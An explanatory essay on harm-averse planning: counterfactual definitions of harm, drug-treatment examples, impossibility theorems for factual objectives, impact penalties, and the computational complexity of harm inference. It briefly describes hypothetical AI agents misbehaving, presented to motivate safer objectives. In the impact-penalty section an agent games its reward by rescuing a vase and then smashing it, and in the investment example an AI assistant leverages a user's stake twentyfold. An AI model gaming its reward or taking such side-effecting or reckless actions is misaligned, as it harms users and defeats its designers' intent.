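# The computational cost of harm-averse planning and the safety of its approximations

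## What does a harm-averse agent have to compute?

Harm-averse planning means giving extra weight to the losses an action would cause. An ordinary planner ranks actions by how good their outcomes are likely to be. A harm-averse planner also considers how each affected person would have fared if it had acted differently, and counts any shortfall against the action. Medicine has long had a similar idea in the maxim "first, do no harm", which puts the duty not to injure a patient ahead of the duty to help. Computer scientists began to define the idea mathematically in the early 2020s, when software was already advising on treatments and steering cars.

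The comparison involves an outcome that never happened. A doctor sees what happened to a patient who took a drug, but not what would have happened to the same patient without it. To estimate that outcome, a planner needs a model of how outcomes come about. Even with a model, the calculation may take more time than the planner has, or the evidence may not be enough to determine the answer, however long the planner calculates.

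### Structural causal models and the three steps

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate, but doctors favour treatment 1, apparently because it doesn't kill anyone.

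Stating that reason exactly requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and from unobserved random inputs called noise. The equations come with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a cycle. All randomness comes from the noise, so once the noise variables have values, one can compute every other variable by following the arrows.

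The noise here can be three yes-or-no facts about a patient. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment. Independently of that, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The equation for survival has three branches: an untreated patient survives if robust, a patient on treatment 1 survives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 survives if not allergic. Resistance makes no difference to a robust patient, so the equation divides patients into six groups.

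| Patient | Share | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40% | lives | lives | lives |
| Robust, allergic | 10% | lives | lives | dies |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24% | dies | lives | lives |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6% | dies | lives | dies |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16% | dies | dies | lives |
| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4% | dies | dies | dies |

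An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value. To find out what treatment 2 does to patients in general, we replace the rule doctors use to pick a drug with treatment 2, then compute the other variables from their equations as before. The last column then shows 80% of patients alive. A counterfactual question is narrower, because it concerns a particular case we already know something about: what would have happened to the same patient, with the same noise, under a different action?

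The standard way to answer has three steps. For a patient who received treatment 1 and died, the first step, abduction, infers the noise from what was observed. Only the two bottom groups die on treatment 1, so this patient was resistant and not robust. The second step, action, changes the equation for the drug to "no treatment". The third step, prediction, runs the altered equations with the inferred noise, and the result is that the patient would certainly still have died. Without abduction, the answer would be the 50% chance of death that a new untreated patient faces.

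Abduction often leaves some of the noise undetermined. Someone who dies on treatment 2 must have been allergic, but may or may not have been robust. 20% of patients die on treatment 2, and half of those (the second row of the table) would have lived untreated. The prediction for this patient is therefore a 50% chance of surviving untreated.

### Harm as a shortfall from a default action

Philosophers have a widely held definition of harm that fits these steps, the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a number. The harm of action $a$, in context $x$, after outcome $y$, is

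$$h(a,x,y;\mathcal{M})=\int_{y^*}s(y^*)\,P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y;\mathcal{M}),\qquad s(y^*)=\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

The context $x$ is whatever the action cannot influence, such as the patient's medical history. $U$ is the utility function of the person affected, which may differ from whatever goal the agent pursues, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the structural causal model. The symbol $\bar a$ stands for the default action, the benchmark for harm; in the example it is giving no treatment. $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and $y^*$ runs over its possible values. For each of them, $s(y^*)$ is the shortfall, the utility that the person lost by comparison. (For outcomes one can list, such as life and death, the integral is a sum.)

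The probability term contains all three steps. Conditioning on $a$, $x$ and $y$ is abduction, replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ is action, and computing the resulting distribution over $y^*$ is prediction. The maximum counts only the imagined outcomes in which the person does better than in reality. It is zero for outcomes in which she does worse, so those outcomes cannot offset the harm from the others. Swapping the two utilities inside the maximum gives the benefit, $b$, of the action.

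If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm to a patient who dies on treatment 2 is 0.5, because abduction gives a 0.5 probability that this patient would have lived untreated. The harm to a patient who survives is 0.

A planner has to decide before it sees the outcome, so it needs the expected harm, the average over outcomes weighted by their probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x;\mathcal{M}]=\int_y P(y\mid a,x;\mathcal{M})\,h(a,x,y;\mathcal{M})$$

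The expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. For treatment 1 it is zero, since everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. The harm rate, the share of patients who end up worse off than under the default, is also 0.1 for treatment 2. The two quantities are equal here because every loss in the example has size 1. They can differ when outcomes are graded, as with pain or income. A drug that slightly harms many people may have a high harm rate and a low expected harm.

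Harm and benefit add up in a simple way. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\bar a,x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a,x;\mathcal{M}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x;\mathcal{M}]$$

The gain in expected utility over the default action equals expected benefit minus expected harm. To prove this, pair each real outcome with an imagined one under the default action. The difference in utility counts as benefit if positive and as harm if negative, and averaging over all pairings gives the theorem. Treatment 1 saves the 30% of patients who would have died untreated and respond to it, and harms nobody, so its gain is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. Treatment 2 saves 40% and kills 10% who would have lived, so its gain is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both raise survival from 50% to 80%.

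A planner that maximises expected utility sees only the 0.3. It will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make it more reluctant, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty and call the result the harm-penalised utility:

$$V=U-\lambda h$$

Here $V$, $U$ and $h$ all refer to the same action, context and outcome. The weight $\lambda$ is the harm aversion. At $\lambda=0$ the planner is an ordinary maximiser, and at a positive $\lambda$ it requires $1+\lambda$ units of expected benefit for each unit of expected harm. With $\lambda=1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.7 and no treatment scores 0.5, so even a mild aversion breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1, which doctors prefer.

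The penalty can also change decisions that look settled. In the same paper, the three researchers applied it to a published dose-response model for the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, and measured harm relative to a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, but with $\lambda=100$ the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, the last 2% of average benefit accounted for 90% of the expected harm. These numbers depend on the model's assumption that the random terms representing a patient's response stay the same across doses, which a trial that gives each patient a single dose cannot confirm.

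The formula does not specify the default action, and the choice of default can change the result. A placebo is the natural default for assessing a medicine's side effects, while standard clinical practice is the natural default for assessing negligence. If the guidelines prescribe treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the doctor's inaction has an expected harm of 0.3 when the default is treatment 1, but zero when the default is inaction. A planner must therefore be given the causal model, the utility function and the default before it can compute harm.

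### What the outcome statistics leave open

Suppose a hospital runs a perfect trial of the two treatments, with millions of patients assigned at random. It learns that 50% survive without treatment, 80% with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 2. It learns nothing else that bears on harm, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The hospital can fill in the total of each column in the table above, but it can't tell which patients make up each total.

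Those totals fit many different tables. The 20% who die on treatment 2 might all have died untreated, in which case the drug harms nobody, or they might all have recovered, in which case it harms 20%, and any figure in between is also possible. Each way of pairing the outcomes is called a coupling, a joint distribution of the outcomes under two actions that agrees with the known distribution of each. Treatment 1 has the same totals, so its harm rate could also be anywhere from zero to 20%. The figures of zero for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2 come from the account of how the drugs work. Treatment 1 either cures or does nothing, and the allergy to treatment 2 is equally likely in robust and frail patients.

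The same gap affects any factual objective, meaning one that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Such an objective can specifically penalise deaths on treatment 2. But Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for every factual objective there is some change in the environment that would make it favour needlessly harmful actions.

### Harm as actual causation

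Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern accepted that treatment 1 is the less harmful drug but rejected the figures of zero and 10%. By their count, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives their yes-or-no definition of harm, and *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives their numerical one.

One objection to the comparative account uses an example from the philosophical literature. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body and would have killed him. Most people think the heart attack harmed him, but on the comparative account it did not, because he would have died without it anyway. The comparative account relies on but-for causation, under which one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. That test fails whenever a backup cause would have produced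 the same effect.

Actual causation corrects the test by letting some facts stay fixed. An action is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and a different action would have changed the outcome with some set of other variables held at their actual values. A further condition keeps irrelevant details out of the cause. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

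The other ingredient is a default utility, $d$, a level of welfare that the person can reasonably expect. It replaces the default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worth less than $d$ when some alternative would have caused a better one. The amount of harm, where $u(o)$ is the utility of the actual outcome and $u(o')$ that of the alternative, is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\}$$

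taken at whichever alternative makes it largest. The minimum stops the definition from blaming people for missing the impossible or the extravagant. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a diner owes a customary tip of $20 and has only $5 in cash. Leaving $5 harms the waiter not at all, and leaving $1 harms him by the value of $4. A diner with $30 who leaves $20 does no harm either, though $30 would have pleased the waiter more.

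On treatment 1, 20% of patients die. This includes 16% of all patients (the fifth row of the table) who would have lived on treatment 2, so treatment 1 harmed them. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, and Beckers and colleagues find no fact that, if held fixed, would have them live without treatment 1, so it did not harm them. On treatment 2, 20% also die, but treatment 2 harmed all of them because it kills before the disease can. If we hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill the patient and take away the drug, the patient lives, as in the Batman example.

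Two changes separate these figures from those of Richens and colleagues, and the table shows how much each contributes. The first is to compare a treatment with every alternative instead of only with no treatment. This raises the figure for treatment 1 from zero to 16%. It also raises the figure for treatment 2 from 10% to 16%, because a further 6% of patients die on treatment 2 who would have lived on treatment 1. The second change, the use of actual causation, adds the 4% of patients who would have died anyway but whom treatment 2 killed first, bringing its figure to 20%. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at being cured, but any level above the value of death would give the same percentages.

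They also object to "no treatment" as the default, because a hospital that treats nobody then harms nobody and would seem to do better than one that gives treatment 2. On their own account inaction does badly, since 46% of patients die untreated when one drug or the other would have saved them. The objection is sound against a planner that only minimises harm, but it has less force against the harm-penalised utility, which also counts lives saved. Treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$ against 0.5 for doing nothing, and loses only when $\lambda$ exceeds 3. The same threshold follows from a rule under debate in precision medicine, which is to treat only if the probability of benefit exceeds $1+\lambda$ times the probability of harm. As Beckers and colleagues describe that debate, A. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend treating whenever the average effect is positive, while Scott Mueller and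 Judea Pearl would give harm more weight, a position that Dawid and Senn interpret as the $1+\lambda$ rule.

The default-action approach has more trouble with a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a drug that sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula returns zero harm, which Beckers and colleagues think is plainly wrong. A defender can reply that the question is whether the drug did harm, so the benchmark should be a placebo. That works, but somebody has to choose the benchmark case by case. A default utility also has to be chosen, as its proponents admit. For example, whether a missing tip harms a waiter depends on whether he works in the United States or in Europe.

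Researchers also disagree about how to add harms together. Richens and colleagues average over possible outcomes. Beckers and colleagues doubt that a plain average matches what people care about, and allow for weighting small probabilities differently and for penalizing harm that falls disproportionately on one group. Most of us think a policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 is worse if all 1,000 belong to one poor community than if they are picked at random.

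What an agent has to compute depends on the definition of harm. The formula of Richens and colleagues uses one alternative action and a probability distribution over the noise. A definition based on actual causation requires a search over alternative actions and over sets of variables to hold fixed. The agent must repeat this search for each setting of the noise, and the number of sets doubles with each variable added to the model.

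### Costly to compute, or not determined by the data

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, measures the difficulty of such searches by how running time grows with the size of the input. It usually considers the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size. A problem can be very hard in the worst case and still be easy on most inputs that arise in practice.

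P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class in which a "yes" answer comes with evidence that is quick to check. The usual example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to the $n$ true-or-false variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A proposed assignment is quick to check, but finding one that works by brute force may mean trying all $2^n$. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

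Most researchers think that some problems in NP are harder than any in P, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. Scott Aaronson put his confidence at 96% in late November 2026, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Calling a problem "NP-hard" therefore means that a fast general method for it is very unlikely to exist. It does not mean that the problem takes exponential time, although older texts often say so, based on a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That conjecture turned out to be false in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves a standard form of satisfiability in time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI had announced a similar result a day earlier. As far as anyone can tell, neither result makes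 planning faster today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The two treatments involve three noise variables and so eight combinations, few enough to add up by hand. A model with 50 such variables has more than a quadrillion, far too many to sum by brute force. But if the planner knows all the equations and all the noise probabilities (a fully specified model), the expected harm is still one definite number. The only difficulty is computing it, and a better algorithm, a faster machine or a tolerable approximation would each help.

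None of those would help the hospital with its perfect trial. Its arithmetic takes a minute, and the harm rate of treatment 2 still lies anywhere between zero and 20%. Statisticians would say the harm rate is not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely, however large the sample. The hospital needs a different kind of information, such as a test that identifies in advance which patients would recover unaided. Suppose it gave treatment 2 to a sample of those patients and 20% died. Since such patients are half of the total, the harm rate would have to be 10%.

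A planner can face both obstacles at once when its model is only partly specified, with the noise distribution and perhaps some of the equations unknown. The data then allow a range of values for the harm, and the planner has to search through all the noise distributions that fit the data to find the ends of that range.

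## Can an objective without counterfactuals do the same job?

Leaving out the counterfactual takes the least computation. A planner with a factual objective needs only the distribution of outcomes under each action, which a good trial provides, and it doesn't have to infer the noise behind a particular case.

In a single, fully known environment, an objective without counterfactuals can do the same job. Once the causal model is fixed, the harm $h(a,x,y)$ is a number for each combination of action, context and outcome, so a designer can compute it once and write it into the objective. With a harm aversion of 1, the designer would score a death on treatment 2 as −0.5 instead of 0 and leave the other scores alone. The planner would then choose treatment 1, as a harm-averse planner does. But the score is −0.5 because half of those who die on treatment 2 would have lived untreated. If that fraction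 changes, the score is wrong, even if the death rate stays the same.

### Why no fixed objective works everywhere

Richens and colleagues state this weakness as a theorem. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 saves as many patients and harms none. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if some policy that maximises it has a nonzero probability of taking a strictly harmful action. Avoiding such actions is an undemanding standard, because people who disagree about how to weigh harm against benefit can still agree that an agent shouldn't cause harm that brings no extra benefit.

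Their Theorem 2 states that the harm-penalised utility, with any positive harm aversion $\lambda$, meets this standard in every environment. If an action maximises $\mathbb{E}[U]-\lambda\mathbb{E}[h]$, no other action can offer at least as much expected utility with less expected harm, because that action would score higher. The argument assumes that the planner computes expected harm exactly.

Theorems 3 and 4 concern factual objectives after a shift in outcomes, which is a change in the outcome's equation or in the distribution of its noise. The agent may retrain in the new environment, but it keeps its old objective. By Theorem 3, some shift makes the user's own utility function a strictly harmful objective. Theorem 4 extends this to every factual objective $J(a,x,y)$, including one learned from human feedback.

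Both theorems require a condition called outcome dependence. For any two of the actions concerned, $a_i$ and $a_j$, the best outcome under one must be better for the user than the worst outcome under the other:

$$\max_y U(a_i,x,y)>\min_y U(a_j,x,y)$$

Theorem 3 requires this condition for the default action and one alternative, and Theorem 4 requires it for the default and two alternatives. The condition fails for a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. Most real decisions satisfy it, because people need outcome data to make them.

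The two treatments show how the proof works. A second world could have the same treatment 2 but a treatment 1 that rescues every frail patient and kills two-fifths of the robust ones. Survival is still 50% without treatment and 80% with either drug, but treatment 1 now harms 20% of patients and treatment 2 harms 10%, so treatment 1 has become the strictly harmful choice. A factual objective gives each drug an average score that depends only on its outcome distribution, which is the same in both worlds. An agent using that objective must therefore rank the drugs the same way in both, and in one world its choice is strictly harmful. The general proof constructs such worlds for any utility function that meets the condition. The same reasoning covers scores that are not averages of a fixed $J$, such as a penalty on variance, provided the agent calculates them from outcome distributions alone.

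A factual objective that rewards the default action whatever happens never leads to harm, because the default has zero harm by definition. The proof excludes this exception by restricting the agent's options so that it can't take the default, and the theorem needs that restriction. The exception has little practical value, since an agent that always takes the default never helps anyone either.

A more important limit is that the theorems prove only that a bad shift exists, without estimating its probability or how much harm would follow. They also compare agents with different information. The harm-penalised planner handles the second world because it is given the new equations. With only the new survival rates, it couldn't tell the two worlds apart either.

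### A cautious investor and a drug dose

To illustrate the problem, Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages an investment. Alice puts $80 into the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her stake by any factor $K$ from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return with certainty, or cancel the investment and give back her $80.

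An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. The usual remedy in finance is to subtract a penalty for variance and maximise $\mathbb{E}[Y]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[Y]$, where $\lambda$ now measures aversion to risk. The best multiple is then $K=1/(200\lambda)$, capped at 20, and it scores $1/(4\lambda)$ when it is below the cap. The trade scores $110-10{,}000\lambda$, and cancelling scores 80. The assistant therefore multiplies when $\lambda$ is below about 0.0031 and cancels when it is above that. It never chooses the trade, although the trade would leave Alice $10 better off whatever the market did.

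The variance penalty counts market swings against the assistant even though Alice had already accepted them. If the default is to leave her investment alone, those swings drop out of the harm calculation, because the same noise affects both the real and the imagined return. A harm-averse assistant therefore counts the trade as harmless and never cancels it. But it can still take large risks. Each extra multiple of the stake adds $100 of expected return and only $8.33 of expected harm, so the assistant multiplies the stake by 20 unless its harm aversion is about 12 or more. A simple factual rule, to maximise expected return without raising the stake, would also have led the assistant to make the trade.

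A variance penalty sometimes reduces harm. In the aripiprazole model, variance rises with the dose, so a variance-averse planner chooses a lower dose, as a harm-averse one does. Richens and colleagues then shift the model by adding a noise term $\eta(10-0.5a)$, where $a$ is the daily dose in milligrams and $\eta$ is a standard normal variable. This noise makes outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and falls to zero at 20 mg. They report that in the shifted model, the variance-averse dose is less effective and more harmful than the dose with the greatest average effect, however small the penalty.

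That result depends on how the noise relates a patient's outcomes at different doses. With a variance penalty of 0.5, the planner chooses about 17 mg instead of 19.3 mg. If we merge all the random terms into one shared by all doses, as the paper's general formula for harm does, the published parameters give an expected harm of about 0.14 points on the symptom scale at 17 mg and 0.10 at 19.3 mg, so the lower dose is worse, as reported. But if $\eta$ remains a separate trait of the patient, as in the equation itself, the figures are about 0.6 and 0.9, and the lower dose is safer. Both versions predict the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, so a trial that gives each patient one dose can't distinguish them. The example therefore supports the general point about missing information better than it supports the specific charge against risk aversion.

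### Penalties on impact

Impact penalties, another family of substitutes, still make a comparison with a baseline, but not for the individual case. Researchers developed them for robots and other agents whose designers can't list everything worth protecting. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room may knock over a vase because nobody mentioned it.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposed to measure an action's impact by how much it changes what the agent could go on to achieve. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from then on, with later rewards discounted, if it took action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then maximises

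$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|}{\mathrm{SCALE}(s)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $a_0$ is the baseline action, typically doing nothing, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the divisor keeps the penalty in proportion. Breaking the vase permanently rules out every goal that involves an intact vase, so it changes many of the $Q_i$.

Attainable utility preservation needs little computation because the agent learns only one extra value function for each auxiliary reward and never performs abduction. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the method beyond toy problems and found that a single randomly generated reward was enough for the agent to finish its task and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead.

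A related penalty, relative reachability, measures how far an action reduces the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with a baseline. The choice of baseline matters much as the default action matters for harm. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase may rescue it, collect the reward and then smash it so that the outcome matches the baseline. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, removes this incentive. In the small grid worlds of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), both penalties performed well with the stepwise baseline. A version of reachability without discounting also did well with the never-acted baseline, but it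 penalises only irreversible changes.

Suppose we apply an impact penalty to the two treatments, with an auxiliary reward of 1 if the patient lives. The attainable reward is 0.5 with no treatment and 0.8 with either drug, so before scaling both drugs incur a penalty of 0.3, which is exactly their net benefit. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. However, according to the reachability paper, it also obstructs desirable changes more than a penalty on losses alone would. Counting only losses would reduce both penalties to zero, which still wouldn't separate the drug that kills robust patients from the one that doesn't.

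Impact penalties can therefore detect lasting damage that nobody thought to describe, whereas the harm formula can detect it only if the utility function covers it. Impact penalties miss harms that cancel out in the average, and they miss neglect when the baseline is doing nothing, since doing nothing then carries no penalty. The undiscounted version of reachability would not penalize an afternoon of needless pain if everything afterwards returned to its previous state.

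### The objection from precision medicine

Some statisticians think planners should leave the counterfactual out even when they could compute it. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) argue for treating a patient whenever the average effect, given what is known about the patient, is positive, because no other rule based on the same information produces more recoveries. A rule that gives harm extra weight leads to fewer recoveries whenever it changes the decision, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call that ethical.

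Their main example comes from their opponents, Mueller and Pearl (2023), who argue in *Personalized decision making* that doctors can make better decisions about individuals by combining trials with records of what happened when patients chose for themselves. In a hypothetical trial, 49% of men recover with treatment and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the treatment. Of all men, 49% choose it and recover, and another 21% decline it and recover. Together, the two sources imply that treatment would save 49% of men and harm 21%. A doctor who requires the chance of benefit to be at least three times the chance of harm would withhold treatment, and recoveries would fall from 49% to 21%.

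A doctor can do better on the same figures by asking each man what he would choose and doing that, which achieves a recovery rate of 70% without weighing harm. Men who choose the treatment and recover account for the whole 49% who recover when everyone is treated, so men who would decline it never recover if they receive it. By the same arithmetic, men who want the treatment never recover without it. Dawid and Senn show more generally that when combined data fix the probability of harm exactly, knowing the patient's own choice makes at least one of the outcomes certain.

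Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove more generally that a counterfactual analysis and a comparison of average outcomes detect harm in exactly the same cases. This holds if the two kinds of data can be properly combined and the comparison also looks separately at patients who would and would not choose the treatment. They conclude that counterfactual logic is unnecessary for detecting harm. But their result concerns what can be proved from the data alone. Knowledge of how a drug works, as with the allergy to treatment 2, can reveal harm that neither approach would detect from a trial.

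Combining the data is also difficult in practice, because the patients in the trial and in the records must be alike. Dawid and Senn point to TARGET, an arthritis study in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen. The two halves of the study had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at the start, and outcomes differed between the halves even among patients on lumiracoxib.

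Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add an objection about accountability. Nobody observes both outcomes for one patient, or can check directly whether a policy achieved its harm-weighted goal. When the data leave a range of possible harms, the analyst also has to choose a rule for deciding under that ambiguity, and different rules can recommend different treatments however large the sample is. Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they warn policymakers that optimising a counterfactual utility will in general mean more deaths.

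Mueller and Pearl, as the rejoinder quotes them, reply that the counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies" and compare it to the use of imaginary numbers in engineering. Beckers and colleagues give a more useful reply, which is that Dawid and Senn's rule is the harm-penalised utility with $\lambda=0$, so the two camps can be seen as choosing different values of $\lambda$. On this view, the extra deaths result from a moral preference for not causing deaths, and the question is how many to accept. Beckers and colleagues side with neither camp. They criticise Mueller and Pearl's reliance on but-for causation and have doubts about Dawid and Senn's maximising of expected utility.

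The reply does not settle the philosophical dispute, because Dawid and Senn can accept the formula with $\lambda=0$ and still deny that a patient's unrealised outcome has any definite value. But their ethical argument does not work against a planner that uses harm only to break ties, such as the one between treatments 1 and 2, because breaking ties this way causes no additional deaths on average.

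Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, worked out how much of the comparison a planner can keep using only trial data. They let the loss from a decision depend on what would have happened under every option, and they prove that trial data determine the average loss only if the loss is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of a single option. Harm doesn't generally have this form. If $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are a patient's outcomes without and with treatment, coded 1 for survival and 0 for death, the harm of treating is $Y(0)(1-Y(1))$, and its average depends on the coupling, which trial data don't determine.

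With two options, any additive loss ranks decisions the same way as some factual loss, which depends only on the outcome that occurred. Suppose a doctor's loss includes a regret term $r$ for the outcome of the option not taken. That term equals $r(Y(0))+r(Y(1))$ minus $r$ of the actual outcome. The sum $r(Y(0))+r(Y(1))$ is the same whatever the doctor decides, so a factual loss that subtracts $r$ of the actual outcome instead gives the same ranking.

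The equivalence can fail when there are three options. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release a defendant, impose supervision or order detention. An additive loss can penalize the judge for a harsh measure when a milder one would have led to no crime, and no ordinary loss reproduces all the resulting rankings. But an additive loss can't include a special penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty has the same form as harm, and to apply it the judge would need to know how the same defendant would behave under release and under supervision.

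## How hard is harm to compute when the causal model is known?

Computing the expected harm of an action can take too long even when the model is fully specified. Some of that time goes to comparing what happens with what would have happened under another action, but much of it is needed just to compute ordinary probabilities, such as a patient's chance of surviving on a given drug.

### Ordinary inference

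Computer scientists usually study such questions in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, without cycles, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. A structural causal model is the special case in which only the noise variables are random, so every other variable's table contains only zeros and ones. Inference means computing the probability that some variables take particular values, sometimes given evidence about other variables.

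Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode a logical formula. The network represents the formula's $n$ variables as fair coins and has a further variable for each "and", "or" and "not". The last of these is true exactly when the whole formula is true, so the probability that it is true equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$. Anyone who could compute that probability exactly could therefore count the satisfying assignments, which researchers believe is much harder than finding one.

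The same encoding works for harm. Suppose untreated patients always live, and treated patients die exactly when the coins satisfy the formula. The expected harm of treatment is then the fraction of coin settings that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly is as hard as counting those settings. Even deciding whether the treatment could harm anyone is as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

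Approximation helps in some cases. An estimate can be within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the true probability (additive error) or within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of it (relative error). Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* collects the known results for both kinds.

| Required accuracy | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Hard | Hard |
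| Fixed additive error | Easy, by random sampling | Hard |
| Fixed relative error | Hard | Hard |

A relative error is hard to guarantee because the estimate must be exactly zero whenever the probability is zero, so it would reveal whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, found that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted classes of formulas he considered. According to *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018), exact inference with or without evidence is complete for the class PP, whose standard problem is to decide whether most assignments satisfy a formula. But evidence greatly affects how hard it is to guarantee an additive error, which matters for harm.

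All these results concern the worst case. Many models are much easier because each variable interacts directly with only a few others. A standard exact algorithm removes the variables one at a time. To remove a variable, it multiplies together all the tables that include it and then sums over its values, which leaves a new table over the variable's neighbours. The running time depends mainly on the largest table the algorithm builds. Treewidth, written $w$, is the number of variables in that table under the best order of removal, minus one. A simple chain of causes has treewidth 1 however long it is. The running time grows in proportion to the number of variables but exponentially with $w$.

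Small treewidth is therefore enough for fast inference. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) argues that it is also necessary for any algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails. Anthropic's 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT contradicts that hypothesis, so the paper's proof no longer establishes that small treewidth is necessary.

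### Two worlds in one network

*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) works out how much computation a second world adds. Its example is a half adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, $A$ and $B$. One gate outputs the sum digit $S$, which should be high when exactly one input is high. The other outputs the carry digit $C$, which should be high when both inputs are. The noise variables are $X$ and $Y$, which represent the health of the two gates, and $U$, an outside source that sets the inputs.

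Suppose $A$ is high and $B$ is low, yet both outputs are low. The sum should have been high, so something is wrong. Would this circuit give the right answer if both inputs were high? A twin network, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994, turns this counterfactual question into an ordinary one:

1. Copy every variable that has a cause. Here $A$, $B$, $S$ and $C$ get copies $A'$, $B'$, $S'$ and $C'$, joined by the same arrows as the originals.
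2. Don't copy the noise variables. Each one sends arrows to both halves, because the real and imagined worlds share the same noise.
3. Enter the observations on the original half: $A$ high and the other three low.
4. In the copied half, cut the arrows into $A'$ and $B'$ and set both to high. Then use any standard algorithm to find the probability that $S'$ is low and $C'$ is high.

If a faulty gate reverses its output and each gate works with probability 0.9, a new half adder handles two high inputs correctly 81% of the time. In this one, the low sum shows that the first gate is faulty, and the correct carry shows that the second gate works. With both inputs high, the faulty gate would wrongly make the sum high, so the probability of a correct answer is zero. The algorithm performed abduction without a separate step, because the evidence changed the probabilities of the shared noise variables,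 which also feed the copied half. To compute harm, a planner puts the action in one half and the default action in the other, then compares the utilities of the two outcomes.

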